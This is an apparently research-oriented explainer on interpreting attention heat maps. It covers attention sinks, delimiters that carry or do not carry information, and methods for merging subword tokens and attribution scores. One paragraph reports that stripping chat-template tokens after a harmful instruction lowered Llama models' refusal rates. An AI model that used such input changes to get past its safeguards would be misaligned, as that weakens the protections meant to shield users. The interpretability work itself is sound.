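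A model with a gate in its design may also still have sinks. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* tested a similar gate in models of about 1 million parameters and could not reproduce the effect. Results from models that small are weak evidence against a result from a model with 15 billion parameters. A figure's author can settle the question for the model being plotted by measuring the first column of its heat map, which takes a few lines of code.

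### Learned sinks

Another remedy gives each head a sink that isn't a token. In its simplest form, this is one learned number $b$ per head, which enters the denominator of the softmax:

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\exp(b)+\sum_{l\le i}\exp(s_{il})}$$

The weights on the tokens then sum to less than 1, and the remainder adds nothing to the output. If the exponentials of the token scores add up to 2 and $\exp(b)$ is 18, the tokens share 0.10 of the weight and the learned sink gets 0.90. The extra key with a zero value vector that Gu and colleagues added to their small models works nearly the same way, except that its score also depends on the query.

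A heat map of such a head can mislead in a new way, because the learned sink has no column. If a plotting program scales each row to its own darkest cell, the remaining 0.10 will look like a full row. Checking the row sums exposes the problem, as long as the software returns the weights before anyone rescales them. The first column may not be empty either, because a head with a learned sink can also put weight on the first token.

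### Models from 2026

Published sink measurements lag behind the newest models. Qwen3-Next uses Qiu and colleagues' gate, according to Kim and colleagues. Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from Moonshot AI, has gated softmax attention in only 24 of its 93 layers. The other 69 are linear layers, which keep a running summary of the text and have no softmax weights to plot. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* notes that K3's developers published benchmark scores but no sink measurements, and nobody else seems to have reported any.

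*MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the attention method of MiniMax-M3. For each receiving position, a small component scores blocks of 128 tokens and selects 16 of them, and the heads attend only within those blocks. The paper reports that nearly every position selects the same early block, which causes an engineering problem by overloading the part of the hardware that processes it. It calls these cases "sink rows". This suggests that the start of the text still attracts attention, but how often a block is selected doesn't measure sink mass, because a head can give little weight to a selected block.

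Block selection also changes how to correct a column average. In a text of up to 2,048 tokens, all the blocks fit within the 16 that can be selected, so the usual correction applies. In a longer text, many cells are zero because their block wasn't selected for that row. A fair average then divides the column's total by the number of rows for which its block was selected.

Replacing attention altogether may not remove the pattern either. Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues (2026) report in *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* that concentration on the first token grows with depth in Falcon-Mamba-7B, which has no softmax attention.

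### Sinks away from position zero

All the model figures above concern the first token, so they would not show a sink anywhere else. Computing the corrected average for every column, on several unrelated texts, with and without a BOS token, can reveal other sinks. Removing BOS shows whether the sink depends on the token itself or on its position, which differs between Llama and Mistral models.

Entropy measures how spread out a row is, which helps to find heads worth checking. A row that gives 0.98 to one token and divides the rest evenly among 63 others has an entropy of about 0.18, compared with 4.16 for an even row of 64 tokens. Entropy doesn't depend on which token is favoured, so it is also low for a head that always attends to the previous token. That head has no sink, because its favoured token changes with every row. A sink requires both low entropy and a high average in one column.

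Measuring only the first column gives the wrong result when tokens repeat. In Gu and colleagues' measurements, the share of heads with a sink in the Llama and Mistral models fell to zero when the text was one token repeated. These models don't add a position signal to the token's vector. The average of identical value vectors is no shorter than any one of them, so the causal mask no longer distinguishes the first position. Gu and colleagues prove that all the positions then have identical vectors. They all have the massive activations of a sink, and the attention spreads out among them. GPT2-XL adds a separate learned vector for each position, which probably explains why it kept its sink in 62% of heads. If a text opens with a row of hyphens or blank lines, it is therefore safer to add up the columns of the whole run before concluding that there is no sink.

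When documents are packed together, sinks can appear in the middle of a map. As Gu and colleagues describe, developers join training documents end to end, with markers at the boundaries, and cut the result into equal chunks, so a map of one chunk may contain several BOS tokens. Some software also stops documents from attending to each other. The first token of each document can then attend only to itself, like a token at position zero, so we would expect a sink in every document. In that case, the correction must count only rows from the sink's own document. If two documents have 64 tokens each and the first BOS has a true average of 0.60, dividing by all 128 rows gives 0.30, and the head no longer passes the threshold.

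The training setup can also move or spread a sink. Gu and colleagues trained a model with two random opening tokens, and 14% of its heads had a sink on the second token, compared with only 2% on the first. In another of their models, the first five tokens could all attend to one another, and the sinks were spread among those five. But with a sliding window, no further sinks appeared at the start of each window.

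Ordinary words can also be sinks. Su and colleagues list words with little meaning among the usual sink tokens in language models, along with initial tokens and strong delimiters. Gu and colleagues note that such words have no fixed position. A high column average isn't enough to identify them, because a word that matters to the text may have one too. One check is to put the same word into several unrelated sentences. If its column is dark in all of them and across many heads, the word is probably a sink.

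### When special tokens score low

In *An Exploratory Study on Code Attention in BERT*, Sharma, Fard and colleagues (2022) trained BERT from scratch on Java code and found that its special tokens received little attention. Average attention to [CLS], which opens each input, and to [SEP] ranged from 0 to 0.10 across the heads, compared with 0 to 0.6 in the English BERT that Clark and colleagues had studied. Identifiers, the names programmers give to variables and functions, received 30% to 45% of the attention in most layers. Sharma and colleagues concluded that identifiers and separators such as semicolons are important to BERT when it models code.

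They divided each special token's score by its number of occurrences, but this explains only part of why the scores are low. [CLS] occurs once in an input, so the division doesn't change its score. [SEP] normally occurs twice, so its total would be at most about 0.20, still far below the English figure.

The division matters much more for the comparison with identifiers. Sharma and colleagues don't say whether they divided those scores in the same way, and they suggest that identifiers may score high because they are frequent. If 40 identifiers share 40% of the attention, each receives 1% on average. A single [SEP] with 5% would then be five times as dark as a typical identifier, and a heat map of the same head would seem to contradict the paper's conclusion.

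The rest of the gap between Java and English may come from the amount of training data. Sharma and colleagues trained BERT on about 165,000 pieces of code, which is a small amount for that model. Gu and colleagues found that sinks disappeared from their small models when they cut the training data far enough below 5 billion tokens and kept the number of training steps the same. Their models had a causal mask, unlike BERT, so this is only a plausible explanation. Training the same BERT on much more Java would test it.

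## When separators and punctuation are idle and when they carry information

A dark comma or line break in an attention map can be an artefact or a finding. Many heads attend to delimiters when they have nothing to pass on, much as they attend to the first token. But a delimiter's vector may also hold a summary of the preceding text for later positions to copy. Researchers have good evidence for both explanations, partly from different models, and the attention weight alone can't show which explanation applies to a given figure.

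### The separator in BERT

The view that separators are idle goes back to Clark and colleagues, who ran BERT on 1,000 random Wikipedia segments, each made of two consecutive paragraphs with [CLS] in front and a [SEP] after each paragraph. The two [SEP] tokens received over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10. A version of BERT that ignores capital letters behaved similarly, so the pattern is probably not an accident of one training run. Clark and colleagues point out that [SEP] and [CLS] are in every input and that training never masks them, while full stops and commas are the most common tokens apart from "the". All of these are therefore available as a default target for a head that needs one.

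In the map's [SEP] rows, more than 90% of the attention went to the two [SEP] tokens. This is good evidence against the explanation that heads attend to [SEP] because it holds a detailed summary of its paragraph, since [SEP] would have to attend broadly to the paragraph to collect one. It could still hold a small summary, because up to 10% of its attention went elsewhere and it may have gathered some information in the lowest layers.

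The no-op reading also fits what individual heads do. In head 10 of layer 8, direct objects attend to their verbs, and the most-attended word is the correct verb 86.8% of the time. Words that aren't nouns mostly attend to [SEP], so this head uses [SEP] as a default. Clark and colleagues found this pattern by looking at examples and did not count how many heads behave this way.

Their last piece of evidence is a gradient, which estimates how much the model's loss would change if one attention weight changed slightly. For a head with output $o_i=\sum_j\alpha_{ij}v_j$, it is

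$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_{ij}}=g_i\cdot v_j$$

where $L$ is the loss on guessing masked words and $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's output at position $i$. From layer 5 upwards, where attention to [SEP] becomes high, the gradients for [SEP] become very small. The value vector of [SEP] must then be short, or point in a direction that hardly affects the loss. In both cases, a little more or less attention to [SEP] makes almost no difference.

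A near-zero gradient means that a small change in one attention weight would barely affect the loss. Removing a whole sink also rescales the rest of the row, as in the eviction experiment with Llama-2, so the gradient doesn't show that the column is safe to delete. Nor does it predict what would happen if [SEP] held a different vector. The loss concerns masked words in Wikipedia, so a BERT model fine-tuned to compare two texts might use [SEP] differently. Clark and colleagues present the no-op explanation as speculation.

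### What to check

A delimiter at position $d$ adds $\alpha_{id}v_d$ to a head's output at position $i$. Let $\bar v$ be the average value vector of that kind of delimiter over many texts. Then

$$\alpha_{id}v_d=\alpha_{id}\,\bar v+\alpha_{id}\,(v_d-\bar v)$$

The first term, the weight times the delimiter's average value vector, changes with the text only through the weight. Only the second term, the weight times the part of the value vector specific to this text, can pass on what the delimiter holds about the text before it. Suppose a comma has a weight of 0.40, an average value vector of length 0.5, and a text-specific part of length 0.05. The comma then adds a vector of length about 0.20, of which only 0.02 depends on the text. A noun with a weight of 0.05 and a text-specific part of length 1 adds 0.05. The noun looks paler in the heat map because it has an eighth of the comma's weight,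 but it passes on more about the text.

To find out whether a delimiter carries information, a figure's author has to check what information the delimiter receives, what information later positions get from it, and how the output changes when its content is replaced with content from another text.

The delimiter's row shows where it attends, which gives a first idea of what it gathers. Comparing the delimiter's vectors over many texts is a more direct check. If they are nearly identical, it has gathered nothing. If they differ, a probe (a simple classifier trained on the vectors) can test whether they contain a particular fact. The delimiter's column shows which positions attend to it, but the weights have to be read together with the value vectors. To test the effect on the output, the experimenter replaces the delimiter's vector with that of the same delimiter in another text, or with the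 average over many texts. This removes the text-specific part and keeps what all such delimiters have in common. Deleting the token or setting its vector to zero changes both parts, so the experimenter can't tell whether the output depended on a stored fact or on a fixed signal such as "a clause has ended".

| What it gathers | What later positions take | Effect of replacing its content | Reading |
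|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Almost nothing | None | Idle |
| Nothing | The same vector in every text | None | Fixed signal |
| A fact about the text | Little or none of that fact | None | Stored but unused |
| A fact about the text | That fact | Output changes accordingly | Carries information |

Clark and colleagues report evidence on the first two columns but never replaced the content of [SEP], so their case that the token is idle is strong but incomplete.

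### Sentiment stored at commas

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues replaced the content of commas in Pythia-2.8B, an open research model. They gave the model short stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them, each described in a phrase that ends with a comma. Both people are invited to a gala, and the model has to complete a sentence such as "John feels very". The researchers measured how strongly it preferred "excited" over "nervous" or the reverse.

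Several heads attended mainly to the comma after the phrase about the right person, rather than to the words in it. To test whether the comma mattered, Tigges and colleagues replaced the value vectors at chosen positions with those from a story with the opposite preferences. Replacing them at the whole phrases, commas included, lowered the difference between the scores for the two words by 75%. Replacing them only at the words lowered it by 38%, and only at the commas by 37%, so in this task the commas mattered about as much as the words in the phrases.

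The experimenters kept all attention weights fixed, because the model might otherwise have attended less to the altered commas. The figures therefore show what the commas contribute when heads attend to them as they did in the original story.

This effect grew with distance from the phrase. Tigges and colleagues wrote versions of the story with full stops after the phrases, followed by irrelevant sentences. With no extra text, changing the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of changing the phrases. The ratio rose to 0.63 with 10 extra tokens, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22. A full stop that looks unimportant in a one-line example may matter more in a long document, though this result comes from a single task and at most 22 extra tokens.

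The stories are artificial, so the test on real film reviews is more convincing. Tigges and colleagues chose reviews with at least one comma that the model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. They had previously found a direction in the model's vectors that represents positive or negative sentiment. Removing this direction from every token lowered accuracy to 62%, and removing it only from the commas lowered it to 82%. Removing random directions from every token changed almost nothing. The commas account for 18 of the 38 points lost, or nearly half. Their share is smaller when measured by the score difference between "Positive" and "Negative", which fell by 18% for the commas and by 71% for all tokens.

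They also replaced each comma's vector with the average comma vector, and accuracy fell by 19 points. If the commas had been idle, or had carried only a fixed signal, the average vector should have worked nearly as well.

### What deleting punctuation shows

Evidence that punctuation carries information about earlier text also comes from a wider range of models. In *LLM-Microscope* (2025), Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues trained a decoder to reconstruct the text before a token from that token's vectors alone. In models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families, the reconstruction worked best from determiners and punctuation marks and was among the worst from nouns. This shows that the information is present at punctuation marks, but not that the language model uses it, since the decoder was itself a trainable copy of that model and may have learned to use information that the original doesn't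 use.

Razzhigaev and colleagues deleted these tokens from the input to test whether models need them. The table gives accuracy in percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and on BABILong-4k, where the relevant facts are scattered through up to 4,000 tokens of unrelated text.

| Model | MMLU | MMLU without punctuation | BABILong | BABILong without punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
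| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.8 | 39.1 | 42.0 | 37.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.3 | 41.1 | 37.3 | 32.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 43.0 | 41.9 | 38.8 | 35.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.2 | 34.8 | 36.6 | 33.3 |

The losses are about one point on MMLU and three to five points on BABILong. Larger losses on long texts would fit the increase with distance in Pythia. But text without punctuation is also harder for both people and models to understand, and unlike most training text. The experiment can't separate the loss of stored information from the loss of sentence boundaries.

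Another of their conditions makes the storage explanation less certain. They asked GPT-4o to remove only the function words and punctuation it considered unnecessary for the meaning. This selective deletion lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's BABILong score to 30.8%, while deleting all function words and punctuation lowered it to 32.2%. If the losses came mainly from missing storage, removing fewer tokens should have done less harm.

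### A rhyme at the newline

The best-known example of a delimiter that carries information is a newline in a poem. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) describes the original experiment, which Anthropic researchers published in 2025. Claude 3.5 Haiku was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the newline, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed these features and added one for "green", the last word changed only if they intervened at the newline. In a separate test on 25 poems, adding the feature for a chosen word made the line end with that word 70% of the time. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

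Other models can hold information about the rhyme at the newline without using it. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained probes to predict the rhyming word from vectors in the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In the largest model of each family, the probe worked much better at the newline than at the first word of the new line. They then replaced the newline's vector with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this gave the second line the other rhyme in up to 63% of samples. The uncertainty range is wide (48% to 78%) because they used only five pairs of prompts. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the replacement had almost no effect at any layer, and the models kept taking the rhyme from the last word of the first line.

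The newlines in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B are the "stored but unused" case in the table above. Ma and Rui suggest that this could happen if the newline attends strongly to the rhyming word, since its vector will then contain the rhyme whether or not any later computation needs it. Good probe results are therefore not enough to show that a newline holds a plan. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that Qwen-3 models do little planning in couplets, even though the larger ones rhyme more than half the time, so successful rhyming is not enough to show planning either.

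Ma and Rui used attention weights to help find the mechanism in Gemma-3-27B. They ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by their weight on the rhyming word in the newline's row. The top three weights were about 0.99, 0.97 and 0.95. Replacing these three heads' outputs at the newline hardly changed the rhyme, but replacing those of the top five changed it in 46% of samples. The heat map helped to identify the right group of heads, but its three darkest cells were not enough to explain the behaviour.

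Jacopin looked for the same effect in four smaller open models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Replacing the newline's entire vector at every layer with one from a nearly identical poem changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 at baseline. The experiment was large enough to detect an effect of 1.4%. Jacopin thinks this limits where the original result applies but doesn't refute it.

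Another of his tests shows why an intervention's effect has to match the claim. When he added a feature for a chosen word at the newline, that word became the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme at the end stayed the same. Someone who only checked whether the text changed would have counted this as a success.

### Chat-template markers

Chat models receive each message inside a template, whose special tokens mark where a user's turn ends and the model's turn begins. These tokens can carry information beyond formatting. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) compared the vectors at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last template token after it. The vectors at the end of the instruction clustered by whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the template clustered by whether the model refused.

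Removing the template tokens after the instruction also lowered the refusal rate for harmful instructions, from 100% to 85.3% in Llama-2-chat-7B and from 96% to 58.9% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Like deleting punctuation, this gives the model an unfamiliar kind of input, so the drop doesn't prove that the tokens store a refusal signal. The steering experiments are better evidence. Adding the harmfulness direction to the model's vectors could cause refusals, but the harmfulness and refusal directions had opposite effects on the reply in a task designed to separate the two.

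The last template token differs from other delimiters because the model predicts the first word of its reply from that position. If the model refuses in its first word, that decision must be present there by the upper layers. The token's row in the map shows where the information for the reply comes from, so it is at least as relevant as the column. A dark column would still need the checks above, because clustering shows what the token's vector contains but not how much later positions copy from it.

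### When the first token holds content

Under a causal mask, the BOS token can't gather anything from the text. Consistent with this, Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) found in *BOS Summary* that the vector at the first position was nearly the same for every input in two models that process images and text, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B.

Zhu and colleagues then changed the mask in a single layer so that the first token could attend to the whole prompt, and left the mask for every other row unchanged. To test whether the token now held information about its own prompt, they tried to match each of its vectors to the right prompt out of 500. Guessing would succeed 0.2% of the time. Using vectors from the best layer, they matched about 68% correctly in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 97% in Qwen3-VL-8B.

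Once the first token held content, it also received less attention in later layers, but a larger drop in attention did not come with a larger gain in accuracy. In Qwen3-VL-8B, attention to the first token fell by 52 percentage points, and average accuracy was 1.36 points above the best alternative method. In Llama-3.1-8B, attention fell by only 2 points, but accuracy was 3.60 points above the best alternative. The first column of a heat map can therefore look almost unchanged even though the first token carries much more information. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the stored content, because the other tokens also received more attention and Zhu and colleagues did not measure the two effects separately.

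In some unmodified models, the attention mask lets BOS gather information. PaliGemma2, a Google model that answers questions about images, places BOS between 256 image tokens and the question, and all of these tokens can attend to one another. Ruiz (2025) found in *Drilling Down into Multimodal Attention* that BOS attended evenly to many image tokens in the middle layers. The question tokens attended to BOS at least as much as to all the image tokens combined. Ruiz suggests that BOS acts as a "broker" that collects visual information and passes it on to the text.

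This hypothesis would explain how the model answers questions while its text tokens attend so little to the image, but the only evidence for it is attention weights. The average weights were almost the same over 1,000 images with different questions. Ruiz takes this as a sign that the broker role is robust, but an ordinary sink would be just as stable. BOS could plausibly gather image information, because it attends to the image and the mask allows it. However, the weights don't show whether the text tokens then receive a useful summary or a short vector that adds almost nothing. Ruiz notes that the missing test is to intervene on the BOS token, and that the broker role may belong to whichever text token comes first.

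### Why the answer differs by layer and head

The same delimiter can be idle in one layer and informative in another because its vector changes from layer to layer. In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the vector at the rhyming word changes the rhyme in the early layers, but this effect drops sharply around layer 30. Replacing the newline's vector starts to change the rhyme at about the same depth, and the effect peaks at layer 33. Heat maps from layers 10 and 35 would show the same newline on the axis, even though its vector controls the rhyme only at the later of the two layers.

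Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, compared layers in three models fine-tuned to answer logic questions. A typical prompt states that Harry is tall and that tall people are round, then asks whether Harry is round. At each layer, they zeroed either the vectors of the full stops and question mark or all the other vectors. The punctuation was both necessary and sufficient for good answers in 5 of the 12 layers of GPT-2 small, 1 of the 24 layers of a DeepSeek model, and none of the layers of a Gemma model.

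In GPT-2, the full stops were necessary in layers 0 to 4, while the question mark was necessary and sufficient in layer 4 and in the last five layers. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that information moves from the full stops to the question mark around layer 7. But the question mark may matter in the last layers mainly because it ends the example prompt, and GPT-2 predicts its answer from the final token. Zeroing is also a crude test, for the reason given above.

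Their other experiment avoids both problems. They replaced the vector of the first full stop with one from a different text and asked a question about that text. In the DeepSeek model, the answer fitted the other text about 20% of the time when they replaced the vector in the first layers, about 60% at layer 4, and about 20% in later layers. The full stop seems to carry the sentence's content mainly at layer 4. In Gemma, the replacement had almost no effect at any layer.

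Heads within a layer can also differ, because each has its own value matrix. For head $h$, the value vector of a delimiter is $W_V^{h}x_d$, where $x_d$ is the delimiter's normalised vector and is the same for every head in the layer. If $x_d$ contains the sentiment of a clause, a head whose matrix preserves the sentiment direction will copy the sentiment to later positions, while a head whose matrix maps that direction to zero will not, even if both give the delimiter the same attention weight.

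Even a single head can treat a delimiter differently from row to row. In BERT's direct-object head, objects attend to their verbs, while most other words attend to [SEP]. A delimiter's position in the text can also affect whether a feature is active on it. *What's the plan?* (2026) examined a feature in Gemma 2 9B that is active on words rhyming with "light". The feature was also active on the newline after the first line of a couplet, where a rhyme is still needed, but not on the newline after the second, where the rhyme is complete. This pattern held across a sample of 100 couplets. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B was not active on newlines at all.

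Averaging over heads hides these differences. Suppose a layer has 16 heads. One gives a comma a weight of 0.40 and copies sentiment from it, eight dormant heads also give it 0.40, and the other seven give it zero. The comma's average weight is then 0.225, and eight ninths of its colour comes from heads that add almost nothing to the layer's output.

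## Words split into several tokens, and how to merge them

Tokenizers split many words into several tokens, so one word can fill several rows and columns of a heat map, while commas and full stops are usually single tokens. Most readers want to know about words, so authors often merge the pieces. The merging rule can determine which word is darkest.

### Why tokenizers split words

Most language models use a tokenizer based on byte-pair encoding. Its developers start from single characters and repeatedly add the most common pair of neighbouring units in a large sample of text to the vocabulary as a new token. For example, "t" and "h" become "th", and later "th" and "e" become "the". The process stops when the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, such as 32,000 tokens for Llama-2-7B or 128,000 for Llama-3-8B.

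Tokenizers give frequent words their own tokens and split rare words and names into pieces, based on frequency rather than meaning. For example, Llama-2-7B's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern" (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024, *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*). It splits "Hawaii" into two tokens but "hawaii" into four. Some tokenizers also split every number into single digits.

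Languages with little text in the tokenizer's training data get few tokens of their own. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren et al., 2024) reports that a text in another language can take up to 13 times as many tokens as its English equivalent.

### What splitting does to the weights

Splitting a word into several tokens can change the total attention it gets. Suppose a single-token word has a score whose exponential is 1, and the exponentials for all the other tokens add up to 9. The word then gets 0.10 of the attention. If the tokenizer splits it into two pieces that each have the same score as the whole word, each piece gets 1/11, for a total of about 0.18. If the two pieces have equal scores, the total stays at 0.10 only when each score is lower than the whole word's by the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69.

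Words split into more tokens also receive more total weight from a head that attends uniformly. In a row of ten tokens, such a head gives 0.10 to each, so a word split into four tokens gets 0.40 in total, though its cells are the same shade as the rest. The word's extra width may also affect how readers judge it.

### Attention between pieces of the same word

Some heads link tokens because they are pieces of the same word. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) calls these subword joiner heads and defines them as attending only to earlier pieces of the current word. *Information Flow Routes* (2024) found such heads in the lower layers of a language model, where they were among the most important heads for the later pieces of words but unimportant for other tokens. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) describes a head in layer 2 of Pythia-2.8B in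 which the last piece of a four-token word attends most strongly to the first piece.

Kaplan and colleagues took 5,571 two-token words from Wikipedia articles and measured the average attention weight from the second token to the first at each layer of Llama-2-7B. The weight was high in the first two or three layers and then fell by up to about 90%. As a control, they measured the attention weight from single-token words to the token before them. This weight also peaked early, but at a much lower level, and in later layers it was higher than the weight between the two tokens of a split word.

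In a low layer, a dark cell just left of the diagonal can come from a general preference for nearby tokens or from the model combining the tokens of a split word. Both seem to be built into the model's weights. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) derived explanations for both from GPT-2's first-layer weights alone, without running the model on any text.

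### Where the word's meaning gathers

By the middle layers, the vector at a word's last piece often represents the whole word. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by inserting the last piece's vector into a new prompt that asked Llama-2-7B to repeat a word. The model wrote out the full word in 64% of cases with vectors from layers 5 to 7, although it had never received such a vector as input. No layer's vector worked for 22.6% of words. Some of these failures may be due to the method, since a model could represent a word and still fail to repeat it.

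A simple classifier using the last piece's vector distinguished real words from nonwords made by shuffling pieces with 89% accuracy. For words of at least three pieces, its accuracy was only 61% when it used the second-to-last piece's vector. The model therefore has to reach the end of the word to make this distinction well, and a common sequence of pieces is not enough.

As the last piece's vector comes to represent the whole word, it loses information about the piece itself. Feucht and colleagues trained probes to recover the current token and its neighbours from a vector in Llama-2-7B. The probes' accuracy for the current and preceding tokens dropped sharply in the early layers at the last pieces of multi-token words, but not at other tokens. In a middle layer, the vector in the column labelled "astern" probably represents "northeastern", so the column may have nothing to do with the meaning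 of "astern".

*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) identifies the components that merge split words in Llama-2-7B by splitting words the model normally treats as single tokens. Some pairs of split words shared their last piece, such as "po" + "or" and "err" + "or". The model reconstructs "poor" well and "error" badly, so the researchers copied the attention output at "or" in the second layer from the "poor" run into the "error" run. Across all such pairs, this closed 53% of the gap between the failed run and a good representation of the other run's word. When the pairs shared their first piece, copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the feed-forward network's output closed 53%. Attention brings a signal about the earlier pieces, and the feed-forward network combines it with the last piece to form the word.

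The signal depended almost entirely on the value vectors at the first piece. Copying the attention pattern from one run to the other had a negligible effect. Two heat maps can therefore look alike even though the model has recognised the word in only one run.

A reader also can't tell from the labels whether the model will recognise a word. Llama-2-7B handles "ad" + "vanced" almost exactly like "advanced". After "advance" + "d", which looks like the more sensible split, it predicts continuations such as "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treats "d" as the start of a new word. Busigin and Pinter found the same two-stage process in twelve models. It took one to five layers in models with rotary position encoding and five to ten in models with a learned vector for each position. They tested only English words that also exist as single tokens, but Kaplan and colleagues' results on naturally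 split words are consistent with theirs.

In a model with a causal mask, splitting a word into tokens matters most when an author looks up a keyword's row. Feucht and colleagues mention that "patrolling" is split into "pat" and "rolling". The row for "pat" can't depend on the later token "rolling", so it shows where the model attended when the word could still have been "patient" or "pattern". An author who searches the tokens for the start of a keyword will plot this row. It is better to plot the row for "rolling" and label it with the full word.

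The columns for a word's tokens can be uneven for the same reason. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes some heads that copy whole words and attend to their last tokens, and others that copy one token at a time. If only the last token of a name is dark, the head may still be retrieving the whole name.

### Merging attention weights

Clark and colleagues' rule for turning a token map into a word map is to add up the weights that a split word receives and to average the weights that it gives. For a receiving word $U$ with $|U|$ pieces and a supplying word $V$, the merged weight is

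$$A_{UV}=\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{i\in U}\sum_{j\in V}\alpha_{ij}$$

Each row of the merged map still sums to 1. Every token belongs to exactly one word, counting punctuation marks and special tokens as words of their own, so adding up the merged weights over all $V$ covers each token once:

$$\sum_V A_{UV}=\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{i\in U}\sum_{j}\alpha_{ij}=\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{i\in U}1=1$$

Summing the rows as well as the columns would give a word split into two tokens a total attention weight of 2 instead of 1. Averaging the columns would bring the total below 1 whenever a split word receives any weight.

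The table compares three ways to merge "resign" (0.04) and "ed" (0.05) in the row for "fraud" from the sentence about the minister.

| Rule for the columns | resigned | comma | minister | Darkest after BOS | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.06 | resigned | 1.00 |
| Mean | 0.045 | 0.08 | 0.06 | comma | 0.955 |
| Maximum | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.06 | comma | 0.96 |

Summing the tokens' weights would make the figure's main finding that the head attends to the resignation. If we took the mean or the maximum instead, the main finding would be that the head attends to punctuation, and the verb would rank below "minister".

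Attention weights are shares of a whole, so the sum correctly gives how much of the row went to the verb. It doesn't show that the head attends disproportionately to the verb, because a head that spread its attention evenly would also give two tokens more than one. In this row, such a head would give the verb 0.25 and the comma 0.125. The verb gets 0.36 times its even share, "minister" 0.48 times and the comma 0.64 times. The mean gives the same order, because dividing by the even share amounts to dividing by the number of pieces. The verb's lead of 0.01 over the comma depends on the merging rule and is too small for a headline, but a caption can give both the sum and the mean.

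Clark and colleagues used their merged maps to find the word that each word attended to most. Summing the attention to a split word's tokens makes that word more likely to be chosen. This probably had little effect on their results, because the tokenizer had split few words, but the effect would be larger for a text full of names or chemical terms.

Averaging the rows is harder to justify in a model with a causal mask than in BERT, where every piece can attend to the whole text. Here are two invented rows for the pieces of "resigned".

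| Receiving token | BOS | The | minister | resign | ed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| resign | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.10 | – |
| ed | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

Under Clark and colleagues' rule, the merged row gives BOS 0.50, "The" 0.035, "minister" 0.165 and "resigned" 0.30. Much of that 0.30 comes from the 0.45 that "ed" gives to "resign", which may only reflect spelling. The weight on "minister" comes mostly from the "resign" row, which the model computed before it reached the end of the word. The last piece's row alone gives "minister" 0.08, about half as much, and also sums to 1. That row is the better choice for a claim about what the model attended to once it had the whole word. The average describes the word's pieces taken together.

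If the figure also averages over heads, another disadvantage of the maximum is that the result depends on which step comes first. Suppose one head gives "resign" 0.08 and "ed" 0, while another gives "resign" 0 and "ed" 0.10. Averaging over heads first gives 0.04 and 0.05, so the maximum is 0.05. Taking each head's maximum first gives 0.08 and 0.10, so the average is 0.09. Summing or averaging the tokens gives the same result in either order.

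### Merging attribution scores

Unlike attention weights, attribution scores can be negative, so the scores of a word's pieces can cancel out when added. The table applies five merging rules to a word whose pieces have scores of 0.3, −0.7 and 0.1.

| Rule | Score for the word |
|---|---|
| Signed sum | −0.3 |
| Sum of absolute values | 1.1 |
| Mean | −0.1 |
| Maximum | 0.3 |
| Largest absolute value, with its sign | −0.7 |

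The signed sum makes the word count mildly against the output, the score with the largest absolute value makes it count strongly against, and the plain maximum makes it count in favour. The plain maximum is a poor choice for signed scores because it discards a strongly negative piece whenever any other piece is positive.

The signed sum suits methods whose scores add up to a meaningful total. One is SHAP, which hides different sets of tokens and averages the change each token makes to the output. Its scores sum to the difference between the output for the full text and the output with everything hidden. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) adds up the SHAP values of a word's pieces to preserve this total. *DePass* (2025) splits a model's computation into parts that belong to individual tokens. Its scores sum to the output score, so the signed sum suits it too.

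A signed sum can hide large effects that cancel. If two pieces score 0.50 and −0.48, the sum is 0.02 and the word looks irrelevant. The sum of absolute values, 0.98, reveals the conflict but loses the direction. It also tends to grow with the number of pieces, so it is better reported alongside the signed sum than in place of it. *DePass* notes that a high score on one piece may show what triggered the model's memory of the full word, and any merging rule removes that detail.

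*More Than Words* (2021) used the mean in the highlighted texts it showed to people, with "ailments" split into "ai", "lm" and "ents" as its example. *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) also suggests the mean as one option. The mean keeps long words from dominating the display, but the scores no longer add up to the model's output. If a single piece has all the influence, the mean divides that influence by the number of pieces.

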